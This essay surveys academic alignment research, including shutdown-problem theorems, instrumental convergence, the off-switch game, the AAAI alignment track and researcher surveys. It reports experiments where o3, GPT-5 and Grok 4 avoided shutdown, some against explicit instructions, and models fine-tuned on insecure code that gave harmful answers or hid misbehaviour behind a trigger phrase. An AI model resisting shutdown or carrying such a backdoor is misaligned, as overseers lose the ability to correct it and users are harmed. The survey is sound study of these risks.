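Elliott Thornley, then at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, brought the question to philosophers in *The shutdown problem* (2024). He calls this kind of work "constructive decision theory", the study of how people want artificial agents to choose and how to build agents that choose that way. He describes the shutdown problem as more engineering than philosophy, but thinks decision theorists can help because they have experience stating conditions on preferences and proving what follows.

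He takes most of his starting points from the alignment literature. He accepts that many goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, and that it could be hard to build an agent that always does what people want. He also adopts a narrower version of the problem posed by Soares and colleagues, in which the agent must shut down when someone presses a button, must not try to cause or prevent a press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. His theorems assume less about the agent than theirs, which covered agents that maximise expected utility, and they show when an agent would act on an incentive to interfere with the button.

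The three theorems draw on nine conditions between them.

| Condition | What it requires of the agent | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z | 1, 2, 3 |
| Completeness | Given any two options, it prefers one or values them equally | 2, 3 |
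| Backward Induction | It predicts its own next choice and takes this into account now | 1 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It does not care in itself whether it tried to interfere with the button | 1 |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between prospects it values equally makes no difference to it | 1 |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X rather than Y | 1 |
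| Pareto Indifference | It cares only about how well it does at each step and when a press occurs | 3 |
| Patience | It will accept less now for enough more later | 3 |

The First Theorem is that an agent meeting six conditions will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. An agent that expects a value of 10 from running and 4 from shutting down therefore tries to block the button. The proof assumes that interfering changes only the odds of a press and involves no loss to the agent.

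An agent could escape this result by having no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely be in that position. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers up to five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it has no preference between three facts in a short run and three in a long one. By Completeness it must value them equally, so it prefers four facts in a long run to three in a short one, and three in a short run to two in a long one. Each short run can therefore equal at most one long run in value. Of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6, so in at least 30 it has a reason to want the button pressed or unpressed.

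Interfering with a shutdown button usually takes time and energy, but by the Third Theorem, this may not discourage a patient agent. A useful fact-finding agent should prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. If it also doesn't mind whether it shuts down now or after an idle day, it will prefer finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today and then shutting down. It would give up the 50 facts, and the effort that went into finding them, to stay on for another day. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up, and patience is a large part of what makes an agent useful.

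The abstract of *The Shutdown Problem* that circulated while the paper was forthcoming says the theorems "show" that agents of this kind will often interfere with the button, but the published abstract has "suggest" instead. "Suggest" is more accurate because the proofs concern preferences, and concluding how often agents will interfere also requires a judgement about what useful agents are like.

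### Which condition to give up

An agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one condition of the First Theorem or lack a preference about the button. Thornley therefore asks of each condition whether engineers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether this would help. He finds no condition that clearly meets both tests. An agent that violated Backward Induction would not think even one step ahead. One that violated Better Chances could hardly make sensible choices under uncertainty. Thornley considers it promising to violate Option Set Independence, but Armstrong's technique, which does this, has the faults that Soares and colleagues found.

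The most natural proposal is to train the agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident that the training had worked. An agent penalised for blocking a person's way to the button might learn to avoid only that. It could still mislead people, build a decoy button or pay another agent to do the blocking. Or it might learn a general dislike of interference that was strong enough in training but too weak to stop it from taking an unusually good opportunity later. Making agents impatient would also help, but they would be less useful.

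Thornley was exploring how to give up the condition called Completeness. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may have no preference, and an extra $100 a year in law may not give her one. If she had valued the careers equally, the $100 would have decided it. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent could prefer five facts to four in runs of the same length but have a preferential gap between any two runs of different lengths. The Second Theorem would not apply to this agent, and the First would give no reason to expect it to block or press the shutdown button.

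But a gap is not enough to make an agent leave its button alone. A small drawback doesn't settle a choice across a gap, just as the $100 did not, so the agent might still lack a preference between blocking the button and leaving it alone. A full solution also needs a rule for choosing in such cases and a way to train agents that have these gaps. Thornley continued this work in two 2025 papers, one of which, written with four co-authors, is about agents that choose partly at random. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which is about testing how AI agents respond to shutdown, cites both. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also defends incomplete preferences. It treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game, a model in which a machine serves a person whose goals it has to infer.

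### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Thornley adopts earlier writers' claim that many goals favour avoiding shutdown. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had argued for this informally, and critics such as Yann LeCun had replied that they were projecting human drives onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to settle part of the dispute with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), which passed peer review at NeurIPS in 2021.

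The idea behind the proof is to count goals. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states. It is off in one and still running in the other two. Its goal gives the states rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and each state has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders. If each state is equally likely to be best, staying on is the right choice with a probability of two-thirds.

The theorem holds even if the three are not equally likely. If being off is best for a goal, swapping that goal's rewards for "off" and A produces a goal for which staying on is best, and swapping "off" with B produces another. More goals therefore favour staying on than being off, and the majority grows when staying on leads to more options. Turner and colleagues prove this for Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states and collects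 rewards. The result applies when the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, which is often true if one of the actions is to shut down.

They also define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward an agent can expect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ (between 0 and 1) is how much the agent values the next step relative to this one. The average is over possible goals. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that is off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

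The proof covers optimal policies, which get the most reward possible. Turner and colleagues left extending the theory to the policies that real systems learn for later work, and made no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) dropped the assumption of optimality and covered a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. Neither paper shows that training produces goals in the proportions that the counting argument uses. Engineers choose rewards for a purpose, and the resulting goals could favour shutdown more or less often than randomly selected goals would.

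### Gallow's weaker biases

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental divergence* (2024) examines the instrumental convergence thesis with similar tools and reaches a less alarming conclusion. Gallow wrote the paper during a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and posted a draft on the Alignment Forum for comments before it appeared in *Philosophical Studies*.

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, has desires, and that without careful design they are like a random draw from all possible desires. He thinks it is fair to question both assumptions, since an AI trained for a task may well come to want to do that task. Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis infers that an agent will probably pursue something from the claim that it would be useful to have, and Gallow makes this step more precise. Being a billionaire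 would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

To test the second claim, Gallow gives every way the world could turn out an independent random score for how much Sia wants it. Each score's distribution is symmetric around the same average. He then asks which acts have the highest expected utility. Of any two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. He finds three biases, which appear only when there are more than two acts or when one choice leads to another.

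First, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act whose outcome is certain gets the score of that outcome, while a gamble gets an average of several scores, and averages are less often extreme. The act with the certain outcome is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration, she picks the three acts with chances of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He sees no reason to think that gaining resources or improving one's own mind generally leaves less to chance. The effects of such changes are hard to predict, so the bias may, if anything, make Sia less likely to choose them.

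Sia's second bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or change them and certainly end up with a. She compares the better of two scores with a single score, so if all three come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three. For much the same reason, she also tends to prefer acts that give her more choices later. If she can take a prize today or wait for others, she takes it only if she prefers it to all the rest. With three prizes, each equally likely to be her favourite, she waits two times in three, by the same arithmetic as in the example of staying on.

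Gallow therefore agrees with Turner and colleagues on more than their titles suggest, but they differ on whether a bias towards later choices amounts to a bias towards survival or power. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. If the game lasts at most five rounds, she has six possible plans, because she can take the safe option in any one of the five rounds or never take it. Only one plan starts with the safe option, so if every plan is equally likely, the chance that she pulls the trigger in the first round is five in six, even though that risks her life.

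He also objects that formal work on the thesis usually describes outcomes in too little detail. If a model records only where an agent ends up, the agent can't care how it got there. But an AI that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its work to seize resources. This is a good reason not to read the two-thirds in the simple example as a forecast, but Gallow's random scores are no closer to one. With random scores, an agent might care about any detail of a history as much as anything else, and few engineers would try to build an agent like that.

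Gallow calls the thesis "mostly false", though he finds some truth in it. He thinks the biases give some reason to worry, but not enough to support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that he has weakened some traditional arguments, at least if one knows nothing about an AI's goals, and say the question is still under investigation.

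Other philosophers have criticized the thesis on different grounds. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation is the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow found most plausible. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis needs an account of what promoting a goal means. On one account, an act promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more probable. Sharadin concludes that neither this account nor the main alternative supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

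### The special issue on AI safety

In June 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* page included a call for papers, due 1 November, for a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. The editors were Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Dan Hendrycks. According to Rutgers University, Kirk-Giannini is a philosopher there whose interests include decision theory, and he held a fellowship at the Center in 2023. Hendrycks has a doctorate in machine learning and founded the Center.

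The notice gives no selection criteria and defines the scope only as AI safety. Kirk-Giannini, at least, takes a broad view of the subject. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues for treating all efforts to prevent harm from AI systems on their merits, without arbitrary distinctions. The special issue includes D'Alessandro's *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*. It argues that an AI that followed a deontological theory, meaning a moral theory based on duties and rules, would be less reliably safe than one might expect, though such theories seem good candidates for teaching machines not to harm people. The editors were therefore willing to publish criticism of a popular safety strategy.

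A special issue in an established journal suggests that philosophers consider a problem worth their time, but it is weaker evidence of wide acceptance when the people involved already know each other. The founder of a safety organisation co-edited this issue, and the organisation's fellowship page lists work by D'Alessandro. In the acknowledgements, Gallow thanks both editors, Thornley, Sharadin and D'Alessandro. Such overlap is common in a small specialism and doesn't count against the quality of the papers. *Philosophical Studies* also accepted the paper by Southan, Ward and Semler for a separate issue on superintelligent robots, so interest at the journal went beyond one set of guest editors.

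### Whether the arguments reach catastrophe

The most direct reply to Thornley is Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which questions how much Thornley's theorems prove about danger. Thorstad does not dispute the proofs or most of their conditions. He points out that writers on existential risk need a more specific claim, that it is hard to build a competent agent that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. Showing that an agent would resist shutdown during a harmless task does not establish this claim.

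He also thinks the theorems leave room for agents whose preferences depend on what people ask of them. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when he asks. Some, but not all, ways of building such an agent would break Thornley's assumption that it does not care whether it has interfered with its shutdown button. Thornley's worry about training applies here too, since someone would have to check that the agent had learned to respond to requests in general, even when disobeying would gain it a great deal.

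Thorstad makes a similar objection to instrumental convergence. Survival may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with another, such as respect for what people want, so the argument needs premises about which goals an agent has and how much each one matters. A catastrophe would also frustrate many goals. Assuming that the agent places no value on human welfare, or that its other goals outweigh it, avoids this difficulty. Many alignment researchers would accept something like that assumption, because an AI that cared enough about people to stop would already be fairly well aligned. Thorstad objects that this is a strong premise, which they still have to defend. He also argues that the technical solutions they propose impose a high "safety tax" by making systems perform worse.

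To test whether AI models resist shutdown, Jeremy Schlatter and two co-authors gave thirteen of them a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When told that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted 2 per cent of the time. A team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once they were told either how to shut down or that a more capable system would replace them.

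Thorstad considers these results weak evidence of a catastrophic problem because they concern a single harmless task and most of the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came from one model. His reading is reasonable, but nobody can run the experiment he would find most relevant, in which a system's continued operation would actually cause a catastrophe. Any evidence gathered in advance will therefore have to come from simulations and less serious cases.

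## Alignment at machine learning conferences

In June 2016, two preprints presented alignment questions in terms computer scientists already used. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed research problems for people who build machine learning systems. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", from the University of California, Berkeley, formulated the alignment problem as a game between a person and a robot. Readers could follow both papers without learning a new theory of choice or sharing a forecast about superintelligence.

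### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It argues that extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and that it is usually more productive to describe the risk as a set of practical issues with current techniques. It illustrates five such issues with a robot that cleans an office. Four of the paper's six authors were also technical advisers for Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI that year.

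| Problem | Source of the trouble | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective ignores everything except the task | Knock over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | A trick satisfies the objective | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective is too expensive to do often | Throw away a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers |
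| Safe exploration | The system learns by trying things out | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The world differs from the training environment | Use habits from the office on a factory floor |

Side effects turned out to be hard to define. A robot penalised for any difference between the room now and the room when it started would also try to stop people from changing anything. Its designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but standing still is not always harmless, for example if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

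Another idea was to penalise "empowerment", a measure of how precisely an agent can control its future surroundings. But this measure would give little weight to a button that cuts the power to a million homes, because pressing it or not is a single yes-or-no choice. An agent penalised this way might also break a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later. Amodei and colleagues did not solve these problems, but a graduate student in machine learning could have started work on them immediately.

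*Concrete Problems* circulated as a preprint and contained no new theorem or experiment, so its influence came from its research questions. Some of the work that followed was about oversight. At NeurIPS in 2017, Christiano, Amodei and four co-authors presented a method in which people compare pairs of short video clips and the system infers a reward function that explains their choices. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, without a hand-written reward for backflips.

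Companies later used the same approach to turn language models into assistants. *Desired behaviors*, a study of how alignment became both an ethical and a technical problem in machine learning, quotes OpenAI researchers explaining that they needed it because a language model learns to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. This was the same gap between specified and intended rewards, but it now affected a commercial product.

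Other researchers thought the list was too narrow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) takes three of the five problems and matches each with a failure of a real system. It concludes that the 2016 terms describe many such failures, but that explaining them also requires examining the people and institutions around the system. Amodei and colleagues had sorted accidents by where the technical design went wrong, which mostly leaves out failures such as a company buying an unsuitable product or not supervising it.

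### Learning what a person wants

The Berkeley preprint, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), appeared at NeurIPS and started from a method the field already had. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals by watching her, on the assumption that she is acting efficiently. The paper identified two flaws in using this for alignment. First, a robot that watched someone make her morning coffee and adopted her goals would want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of serving her. The second flaw is harder to fix. Someone who makes coffee efficiently is not teaching anyone how to make it, whereas a good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is.

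They therefore modelled the situation as a game in which both players receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, which the person knows and the robot does not. Both have a reason to help the robot learn θ, so teaching and learning arise in the model without being added as goals. Economists study a related problem, in which an employer chooses incentives for an employee who has his own desires. The robot in this game has no desires of its own, so misalignment can come only from its not knowing θ.

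In one of their examples, the person and then the robot make office supplies. She values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She can make two items in total, and the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.52 and that the robot at first considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If she considers only the value of her own items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot then infers only that θ is above 0.5 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot infers that she has no strong preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, a gain of 3.2.

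Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors also proved that one can convert any such game into a POMDP, a standard model of a single agent that cannot see everything about its situation. Games between several partly informed players are in general far harder to solve. Here the only private information is θ, which makes the problem exponentially easier, and computer scientists could apply existing algorithms. Two years later, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) sped up the calculation by another exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. In the larger problems this made solvable, the person still taught and the robot understood her actions as teaching.

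MIRI had deliberately looked for questions that did not suit the standard methods of computer science. The Berkeley group took a question MIRI also cared about and formulated it so that those methods worked.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the same four researchers, then applied the model to shutdown. It appeared in 2017 at IJCAI, another large AI conference. The paper describes a robot that has a plan and moves first. The robot can carry out the plan without consulting the person, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for her, but it is unsure how good the plan is.

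Suppose the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If she never makes a mistake, she will stop the plan exactly when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does not disable the switch. It gains 4 units over acting at once because it expects her to prevent that much harm.

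Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, a robot facing a rational person never does worse by waiting for her decision, and does strictly better if it is unsure whether its plan is good or bad. The proof uses the same reasoning as a familiar result in decision theory, that free information can't make a rational agent worse off on average. Here the free information is the person's decision, from which the robot learns whether the plan is good.

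This works only if her choice depends on the plan's value. If lightning hit the switch half the time regardless of the plan, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot would do better to act. Soares and colleagues had in effect treated a button press the same way, as an event that carried no information about the agent's goals.

People do make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, she lets a good plan go ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is then worth

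0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This falls below 2, the value of acting at once, when e exceeds 0.4. In this example, a plan is bad with probability 0.4, so the robot waits only while the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. The same rule holds for other probabilities, as long as the plan is more likely to be good than bad and the two outcomes are equally large.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. They also study a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. In their formula, she lets a plan worth U go ahead with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means worse judgement. With β = 5, she makes the wrong decision about 12 per cent of the time when the plan is worth 10 or −10, and 45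 per cent of the time when it is worth 1 or −1.

### Objections to the model

Some criticism concerned the mathematics. For the case of an imperfect person, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had assumed that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve and that the person's errors follow the formula above. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of one of MIRI's affiliated workshops, calls these assumptions typically unrealistic. It extends the original result more than it undermines it, by working out what the robot will do for any pattern of belief and error. It finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

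In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) added a penalty for communication. If waiting for an answer loses 5 units in the example, waiting is worth only 6 − 5 = 1, and the robot acts without asking. They confirm that, with a person of limited rationality, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. They also cover a person who can't rank some of her options.

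A more serious objection is that the robot may be confident and wrong. Suppose it gives its plan a 99 per cent chance of being good and knows that the person errs one time in 20. Acting at once is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Waiting is worth 0.99 × 10 × 0.95 − 0.01 × 10 × 0.05 = 9.4, so the robot bypasses her. Even if she pressed the switch, it would still give the plan an 84 per cent chance of being good, because a slip is more likely than a bad plan. This is sensible if its confidence is justified. But the engineers may have forgotten to include something she cares about, and the robot could not learn about it by watching her.

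Soares and colleagues had raised this worry in general terms before the off-switch game appeared. In 2018 Ryan Carey gave examples in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. He argued that obedience should depend on something smaller that engineers could verify, such as a single module, rather than on all the robot's beliefs about human values being correct.

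The Berkeley group replied in part that a robot that knows a person's goals can still benefit from her oversight, because she may know a fact about the world that it doesn't. In 2017 Smitha Milli and three researchers who had worked on the off-switch game studied robots with a mistaken model of the person. They found that a robot that works out what an imperfect person wants can serve her better than one that always obeys. They also looked at ways for a robot to notice that its model is wrong, and recommended that robots err on the side of obedience. These replies don't remove the objection, because a robot can notice only the kinds of mistake it can represent. The off-switch game shows that uncertainty gives a robot a reason to accept correction, but engineers still have to give it the right uncertainty and make sure it lasts.

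### From workshops to a conference track

MIRI's paper on corrigibility appeared in 2015 at a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Ten years later, AAAI gave alignment a special track in its main conference, with its own section in the proceedings, and it kept the track for 2026. One of the track's three chairs in 2026 was Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of "The Off-Switch Game", who was by then at MIT.

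In its call for the 2026 track, AAAI (2025) said it wanted to present alignment problems as research questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". The topics included interpretability, governance, public participation and the control of systems that surpass human intelligence in some respects.

- Does the paper address a problem central to developing safe AI systems that are aligned with human values?
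- Does it place itself within the alignment literature?
- Does it offer a new method, perspective or analysis?
- Does it evaluate the method or approach well enough to show that it is useful?

Schwarz had faulted Yudkowsky and Soares for neglecting earlier work in philosophy, an older discipline whose members they hoped to persuade. Under AAAI's literature requirement, reviewers could now reject papers for neglecting earlier work on alignment. Papers could not move between this track and the main one, so authors had to decide before submitting whether they wanted alignment specialists to judge their work.

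AAAI (2026) received nearly 29,000 papers for the main track and kept about 23,000 under review after checking that they followed its rules. At the opening ceremony, it reported an acceptance rate of about 17.5 per cent, or roughly 4,000 papers. These figures exclude the alignment track. dblp, a standard computer science bibliography, lists 106 papers in that track (*40th AAAI 2026*), about one for every 38 accepted in the main track.

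There is only indirect evidence of how many papers were submitted to AAAI's AIA track. *AIA track oral talks 1* (2025), a timetable of the track's talks, lists paper numbers up to 752. If AAAI numbered the submissions in order, it accepted at most about 14 per cent of them. Some of those numbers may belong to abstracts that were never followed by a full paper, so the acceptance rate among reviewed papers could be higher. It is therefore unclear whether the track was harder to get into than the main conference.

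Many of the 106 titles concern attacks on the safety training of language models, ways of learning from human preferences, and benchmarks. Others concern diagnosing melanoma, grading the realism of 3D shapes, and writing essays in Chinese. One commenter in the forum debate about academia had predicted that universities would relabel existing work as safety research, and a few of these titles look like examples. But a title gives only a rough idea of a paper's content, and the call included work on explaining AI systems, which would cover an explainable medical classifier.

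### Narrow training and broad misalignment

In January 2026 *Nature*, one of the most prestigious journals in science, published *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). The paper followed up an effect that Betley, Warncke and colleagues had first reported in 2025. They worked at the non-profits Truthful AI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, at several universities and at the British government's AI Security Institute.

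In the main experiment, the researchers further trained GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, on about 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Its answers included harmful advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. Another language model scored how well each answer fitted human values.

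About 20 per cent of the answers to eight questions that the researchers had selected counted as misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The rate depended on the choice of questions and was about 6 per cent on a wider set. In other models, the rate was as high as 50 per cent.

Betley and colleagues ran several comparisons to find out what caused the effect. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The effect seemed to depend on the assistant harming a user who had not asked for insecure code. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a particular phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise, so a tester who did not know the phrase could easily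 have missed the problem.

Other researchers soon built on the result. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers used the same insecure code to turn a newer model, GPT-4.1, into a misaligned "teacher". The teacher produced sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any with bad associations, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned.

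Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, asked why the effect varies so much from one question to the next. They tried different training schedules, but found no good way to keep a model better aligned while it learned the narrow task equally well. A model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict its scores on particular questions afterwards. This suggests that the misalignment depends partly on what the model had already learned, though Zhang and colleagues describe some of the signals as tentative.

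### Whether experiments pass review more easily than theory

Experiments like these have an advantage with referees because anyone who doubts the result can train a model on the same data and check its answers, whatever they think about the future of AI. The reviewers of MIRI's papers could not settle their disagreement with Soares this way. The AAAI criterion about evaluation also suits a paper with experiments better than one with a new definition.

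However, referees at large conferences accepted theoretical work on alignment. The papers on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch game rest mainly on proofs, as does the 2021 NeurIPS paper by Turner and colleagues. The 2026 AAAI track includes an analysis of how much communication a person and an AI would need to reach agreement, and a proof about how fast one method of learning from human comparisons converges.

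Most of the other titles in the track suggest work on trained models. None mentions shutdown, decision theory or logical uncertainty, although authors could choose corrigibility as a keyword. Referees may have been harder on such papers, or very few people may have submitted them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require separate acceptance rates for theory and experiments, which AAAI's totals do not provide.

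Familiar models may have helped alignment papers pass review more than experiments did, and the individual cases fit that explanation at least as well. The theory papers that passed review used Markov decision processes, POMDPs and games with hidden information, all of which referees already knew how to check. Among the MIRI papers in the 2016 review, the one that did best with an outside specialist also belonged to an established field, machine-checked proof. But these are only a handful of papers, and conferences don't usually publish referee reports on rejected papers.

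### What AI researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed large numbers of AI researchers, most of whom never review alignment papers and so have no say in which ones are accepted. Its questionnaires summarise Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable system might have goals that do not quite match human values, which are hard to pin down, and that it would try to stay in operation and gain resources to carry out its task. Respondents then answer the question "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" on a five-point scale from "not a real problem" to "among the most important problems in the field".

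| Year of survey | Whom it contacted | Responses | Response rate | "Very important" or "among the most important" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% | 39% |
| 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% | 58% |
| 2023 | Authors at six leading venues | 2,778 | 15% | 54% |

The question combines two claims, that goals are hard to specify and that capable systems will seek to survive. A respondent who agreed with Gallow about survival could still say yes because goals are hard to specify. The question therefore measures sympathy for the general concern better than belief in instrumental convergence.

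*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, found that 57 per cent considered the alignment problem harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than the others. About 70 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, compared with just under half in 2016. The questionnaire defined safety research broadly, as work that aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI rather than improve its capabilities, so this figure includes people who care about different risks.

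In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Between 38 and 51 per cent of all respondents, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance of such an outcome at 10 per cent or more. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers, also found optimism about AI's effect on humanity.

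The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15 per cent, so the results could have been different if the other 85 per cent had replied. People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about its future, but so may people who are excited about it. The 2024 paper acknowledges help from William MacAskill, Dan Hendrycks and others who work on AI risk, so the survey came from a community that already took the problem seriously. Even if everyone who ignored the survey thought Russell's argument unimportant, about 8 per cent of the researchers contacted would still consider the problem very important, assuming that those who saw this question were typical of all who replied. The true share is probably much higher, but how much higher can't be determined from the survey.

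## What cognitive scientists ask of alignment research

Companies train language models partly on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Cognitive scientists, who study how people think, learn and decide, have examined such judgements for decades. Yet Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that cognitive science has had only "a limited role" in how companies develop the most capable AI systems. They make this claim in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a half-day workshop at the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 meeting. Two of the five organisers, Konstantinos Voudouris and Christopher Summerfield, work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that also funds alignment research.

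### The workshop's questions

The organisers think current training produces fragile alignment, although it uses ideas that cognitive scientists know well, such as learning from rewards. Chatbots often tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. The organisers also cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained on insecure code misbehaved in unrelated conversations.

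The organisers put four questions to their colleagues. What should AI systems be aligned with, given that people's values depend on context, differ between cultures and change over time? How can people supervise systems that know more than they do? How does talking to AI systems change people's values? What does human feedback measure when the people giving it have well-documented biases?

These questions imply that good alignment research should use a realistic model of how people choose, partly for mathematical reasons, and should treat values as varying and changeable. It should also provide evidence of what the feedback measures before anyone trains a system on it.

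### What a choice reveals

Most methods that learn from human preferences assume people are noisily rational, which means that they usually pick the better option but make random mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common version, called Boltzmann rationality. For a choice between A and B, it gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × d))

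Here d is how much more the person values A than B, and b is how consistently she picks what she values more. She chooses at random if b is 0, and almost always picks the option she values more if b is very large. The off-switch game used the same formula, written differently.

Suppose she picks A 73 per cent of the time. The formula gives this figure whenever b × d = 1, so different combinations of b and d explain her choices equally well.

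| d | b | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | She values A somewhat more and is fairly consistent |
| 2 | 0.5 | She values A much more but is less consistent |
| −1 | −1 | She values B more and usually picks the worse option |

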